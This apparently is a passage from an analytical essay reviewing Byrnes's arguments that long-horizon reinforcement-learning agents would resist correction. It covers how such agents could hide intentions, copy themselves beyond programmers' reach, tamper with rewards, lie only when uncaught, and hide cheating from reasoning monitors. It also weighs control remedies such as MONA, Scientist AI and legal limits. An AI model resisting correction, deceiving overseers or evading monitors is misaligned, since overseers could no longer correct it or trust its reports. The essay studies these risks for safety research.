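If programmers tend to switch off or edit an agent that misbehaves, an agent that is good enough at planning will take this into account. Byrnes compares this kind of planning to packing a lunch because the cafeteria might be closed. The agent might hide its intentions, gather resources and copy itself to somewhere the programmers can't reach.

Whether it has a reason to do so depends on how it values a future in which its reward has changed. The sketch leaves this open. In the fitness example, the user's complaint moves the assistant from the hard programme to the moderate one, and the assistant could evaluate that change in several ways:

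| How the assistant values the future | Effect of the correction | What it has reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| By its present reward network | From 9 to 5.5 a week | Keep the complaint from changing the network |
| By whichever network is in place at the time | From 9 to 6 a week | Get a network that gives high scores more easily |
| By the user's ratings | From 3 to 8 a week | Accept the correction, but also get high ratings by other means |
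| As though its present network will never change | None that it considers | Neither prevent the correction nor seek it |

An assistant that judges by its present network would gain 182 points in a year by suppressing the complaint. If it plans as though the network will never change, it has no incentive to do this. Everitt and colleagues analysed designs of this kind in their work on reward tampering. An agent designed this way, however, doesn't prepare for corrections, so it might start a long programme that makes no sense after the next correction. It could also still do harm under its present reward.

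Byrnes also expects resistance to correction because an agent of this type plans with a learned value function, which can differ from the reward its designers wrote. Many people refuse addictive drugs although the drugs would be rewarding, and some people with an addiction take medication that makes the drugs less rewarding. In effect, they edit their own reward to fit what they already value. An artificial agent might protect its learned values in the same way, even if its designers intended it to accept changes. The premise is therefore well supported for some designs, but not every planner must resist correction.

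### Whether trial and error would stop working

Engineers deal with bad rewards by trial and error. They train an agent, see what it does, and if they don't like it, they switch it off, change something and try again. For example, if a boat in a racing game drives in circles, they can reward it for passing points along the course. Byrnes expects this method to keep working for quite a while and to make companies a lot of money. He thinks it will fail suddenly once an agent can deceive its programmers or escape from them. Clumsy attempts at deception might give some warning first, but he expects companies to patch the visible problem and carry on.

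Continual learning makes some parts of keeping an agent aligned easier, because the reward usually corrects a mistaken goal once the agent acts on it. Byrnes says the exceptions to this are actions that can't be undone and things the agent deliberately never tries.

But continual learning also makes the agent harder to check. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that has spent six months planning a new company, while a weaker, trusted AI spot-checks one decision in a thousand. Each decision depends on what the stronger AI has learned over those months, so the checker can hardly judge one without redoing most of the work. A safety test has a similar weakness, because its results apply to the agent as it was on the day of the test, and the agent keeps learning afterward.

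Another reader argued that reward hacking would limit capabilities too. If a million AI researchers learned to write papers that looked good but were wrong, their company would have to solve the problem before it made further progress. Byrnes replied that an owner could promise to press an agent's reward button if it earned a billion dollars, and press it only after the money had arrived and someone had checked for fraud. The agent would need to be good at working towards a distant reward, but until it could seize the button, the arrangement would work without anyone having solved alignment.

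His reply is convincing for business, where people can wait and see whether a plan worked. He thinks it would fail for alignment research, because people can't reliably tell a correct argument from one that merely convinces them. His critic thought that checking solutions was much easier than finding them, and hoped that AI could do the research before it became too dangerous to correct. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which will happen first, and neither side has a good way to predict that.

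The same reader proposed limiting what AI systems can do and resetting their memories, so that they don't gradually learn to defeat the safeguards. The resets would be hard to combine with Silver and Sutton's plan, in which an agent learns from one long stream of experience.

### Whether cooperation would be only instrumental

Byrnes illustrates the rest of his argument with a man named Ahmed standing in a queue. An onlooker can learn that the queue leads to ice cream and that joining it upsets nobody, but this gives them a reason to join only if they already want ice cream. Most people also have some wish to fit in, so seeing what others do affects what they want as well as what they know. An agent without such social drives would learn about human norms but treat them like any other facts. It might follow the norms in the 95% of cases where doing so served its goals and break them in the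 other 5%.

Designers could reward the agent for being honest, but they can only punish the lies they catch. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for a successful lie and a penalty of 10 for a detected one. If people catch one lie in 20, the average reward for lying is 0.45, and training will encourage it. They would have to catch more than one in 11 to make the average negative. Even then, an agent that could tell which lies would go undetected would gain by telling only those. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) says that such training turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

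In the comments on his 2025 post, however, Byrnes says that agents tend to want whatever noticeable thing has usually come just before reward, and not primarily the reward signal. On this account, an agent that has spent years earning rewards by helping people might come to value helping them. Continued training would weaken that value whenever pretending to help earned more reward, so it would be unwise to rely on it. Still, because the agent might come to value helping, Byrnes's claim that we could be "all-but-certain" of hidden hostility is stronger than his argument justifies. Nobody has yet built an agent capable enough to settle the question.

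Byrnes had earlier published a similar critique of LeCun's design, in which a hard-wired intrinsic cost replaces the external reward. LeCun's position paper suggests that designers might encourage empathy by making the agent feel good when it perceives joy in nearby people. By Byrnes's reasoning, a strong planner would then look for any way to produce apparent joy, including drugging people. Hard-wiring the cost so that the agent can't edit it would prevent one kind of tampering, but it wouldn't correct a bad formula. The agent's critic, the module that predicts future cost, may also be wrong in new situations.

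### What pretraining passes on

Byrnes thinks people imitate one another because they want to. Someone is more likely to take up skateboarding if a person they admire does it, and less likely if a person they despise does. A language model in pretraining needs no such motive, because learning to predict what people write also makes it write like them. Byrnes calls this the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior", and thinks it explains why today's chatbots mostly seem kind without secretly planning to betray anyone.

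He illustrates the importance of pretraining with invented figures for a difficult proof. A random network might write the proof with probability 10^−50, a pretrained one with probability 0.1%, and one that has also had reinforcement learning with probability 30%. Pretraining would account for about 156 bits of the improvement and the later training for about 8. But the later training turns a model that nearly always fails into a useful one, and this kind of training can also reward cheating.

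Byrnes expects that more of this training will erode what the model learned from people. Raters can train a model out of being rude or incoherent, but they can't distinguish real kindness from kindness that the model would drop when a better opportunity came. Rewarding success however it is achieved then favours the second kind. He suggests thinking of this as an exchange rate, meaning how much trustworthiness developers lose for each gain in competence, and he doesn't know whether they can reduce that loss to zero.

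Pretrained models already have many faults. Byrnes mentions jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, and the death threats made by an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Human text also includes a lot of lying and manipulation, which a model can learn. But Claude Opus 5.5's record in Vaid's experiments shows that human data and later training can together produce a model that follows the rules, at least in one test.

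A reader of Byrnes's 2026 post suggested in a comment that reinforcement learning might make a language model a far better planner while leaving its human-like goals in place. Byrnes replied by imagining millions of AI systems in a sealed box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make scientific progress, they would need a way to keep the ideas that worked and discard the rest. He thinks this selection would gradually dilute whatever they had learned from people.

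That may be true over centuries, but Byrnes also claimed in February 2026 that systems relying mainly on imitation would never get far beyond human data. Systems that began with pretraining have since settled open problems in mathematics, such as the invariant subspace problem. Either imitation goes further than he expected, or reinforcement learning took these systems beyond human data without obviously making them ruthless. Neither possibility fits his account very well, although writing proofs gives a system few opportunities to act ruthlessly.

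Human data also gives a model a language that people can read, but the kind of agent Silver and Sutton expect might stop using it. R1-Zero took a small step in that direction by mixing English and Chinese, and MuZero's hidden states were never readable. People can still partly understand nonhuman reasoning, since McGrath and colleagues found familiar chess concepts inside AlphaZero. But they had to know which concepts to look for, and researchers wouldn't know to look for a new idea about how to deceive people.

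Readable reasoning doesn't always reveal cheating, either. In 2025 OpenAI researchers reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* that they could often catch a model cheating by reading its written reasoning. When they penalized the model for thoughts about cheating, it learned to keep cheating without writing those thoughts down. An agent trained without human data would therefore lose the useful safeguard of readable reasoning, though developers can also destroy that safeguard by penalizing the thoughts it reveals.

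### Five remedies

Researchers have proposed several ways to make such agents safer, and they differ in how much of Silver and Sutton's plan would survive:

| Remedy | What it changes | Long-term planning |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the reward | The agent has to work out what people want | Stays |
| Built-in social drives | The reward makes kindness valuable in itself | Stays |
| Approval over short horizons | Later outcomes no longer train the agent | Only the overseer looks far ahead |
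| Scientist AI | The system predicts and explains but has no goals | People or a separate agent must do it |
| Legal limits | Developers may not build the most capable planners | Allowed below a certain level of capability |

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed the uncertainty approach in 2016. In their assistance games, a person and an agent share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. The agent treats instructions, ratings and attempts to switch it off as evidence about that reward. In Silver and Sutton's sketch, by contrast, the agent treats the network's output as the reward itself.

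Suppose an assistant estimates that a strict diet has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Imposing the diet is worth 2 on average. If the assistant asks first, and the user reliably accepts a good diet and vetoes a bad one, the average value rises to 6, so the assistant has a good reason to let the user stop it.

This reason weakens as the assistant learns. At 99% confidence, imposing the diet is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9. If the user makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, asking is worth only 9.4, so the assistant does better to impose the diet without asking. That would be fine if its confidence were justified, but Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that mistakes in the agent's model of possible rewards can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command, so someone still has to write a model that includes what people really want.

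Byrnes would rather give the agent something like human social instincts. He guesses that the human genome builds compassion and norm-following into the brain's reward system with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. He thinks this works because the reward depends partly on a person's thoughts, not only their actions. Such a reward could in principle distinguish a wish to be honest from a wish not to get caught.

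Nobody knows what those lines of code are, as Byrnes admits. Engineers would also have to read the agent's thoughts well enough to reward them, which could be especially hard if it doesn't think in human terms. A commenter pointed out that the agent might learn to think in ways that avoid the penalty. People do this too, such as when they stop paying attention to suffering because it is too painful. Human drives have also never been tested in a mind with far more power than everybody else.

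Google DeepMind researchers introduced myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) in 2025. It rewards each action for its immediate results and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The action's actual later results don't affect its reward, so the method doesn't reinforce plans in which an innocent-looking step makes cheating possible afterwards. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were too easy, and MONA avoided this.

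MONA can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, and it restricts the agent to plans whose value the overseer can recognize in advance. That restriction is very close to the human prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to escape. Under MONA, their health assistant couldn't learn from next month's heart rate that today's strange advice was good. Byrnes accepts that short horizons would reduce the danger, but he regretfully agrees with Silver and Sutton that general intelligence probably requires long-term goals.

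In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building an AI that is not an agent. Their Scientist AI would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, without trying to change the world. Silver and colleagues had objected in 2021 that prediction supplies no principle for choosing actions, but for Bengio's purposes this is an advantage.

A Scientist AI could also check an agent's plans and block those that seemed too dangerous. The threshold would have to be very strict for an agent that acts often. If the agent took 1,000 actions a day and each had a 0.1% chance of causing harm, it would take about one harmful action a day on average. The larger difficulty is that many users want things done, and they could ask the Scientist AI which action would best achieve a goal and have another program carry it out. That would bring back much of the danger.

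Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that governments should stop developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and should control the resources needed to build them. Their reason was that safety tests may not work on such an agent. It could recognize a test and behave well until the test was over, and a test realistic enough to fool it might be dangerous.

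This is the only one of the five that doesn't depend on a technical method working, but governments would have to define "long-term" and "sufficiently capable" and enforce the rule everywhere. A company could also try to get around it by linking many short-term agents. An ordinary fitness assistant might remain legal even if it planned months ahead, but the superhuman agents that Silver and Sutton forecast probably wouldn't.

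### Sutton and Silver on control

Sutton has argued against this kind of regulation. In a speech in Edmonton, he urged people to approach AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. He prefers decentralized cooperation, in which people and machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. That September, he said in Shanghai that people fear AI partly because it has become so politicized, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

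He also questions whether alignment should last forever. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a discussion between Sutton and Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas about whether AI agents could become something like citizens and live alongside people as equals. Gillian Hadfield, who also co-wrote the proposal for legal limits, moderated the discussion.

In his interview with Patel, Sutton gave four reasons for thinking that AI, or people enhanced by AI, will eventually succeed humanity: no single authority decides how the world should be run, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power over time. He thinks people can choose to regard AI as their offspring and be proud of what it achieves.

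Even if all four reasons are correct, they don't settle how the successors will treat people, which is what alignment researchers want to influence. Byrnes doesn't think Sutton wants humanity to die out. He thinks Sutton sees only two options, building superintelligence as fast as possible or preventing it forever with a worldwide dictatorship, and overlooks the option of trying to build an AI that cares about people.

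Decentralized cooperation also works best when each side needs the other and would lose a lot in a fight. Byrnes points out that Europeans arriving in the Americas could have gained from trading with the people who lived there, but often gained more by taking their land. A commenter on his post added that the same could happen with AI if human labour became worth little to it while the resources people hold remained valuable. Sutton's hope may well be justified among equals, but he expects AI to become much more capable than people.

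Silver has been more willing to treat safety as an unsolved problem. He has endorsed the view that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On a Google DeepMind podcast in 2025, he said that an agent whose overall goal was human well-being could notice people's distress and stop making too many paperclips. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes welcomed the concern but didn't think Silver's idea solved the problem, since the agent could also learn to control the signs of distress.

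These remarks predate Silver's own company, which his co-founder George Rose set up in November 2025, according to Fortune (2026). They apply less well to the company's plan than to a health assistant. Huang and Lin introduce the superlearner by asking what it means to build "a mind that is not a copy of our own". Training it in a simulation without people would keep it from hurting anyone at first. But it would have no one whose distress it could learn to notice, and it might be highly capable before it met its first user.
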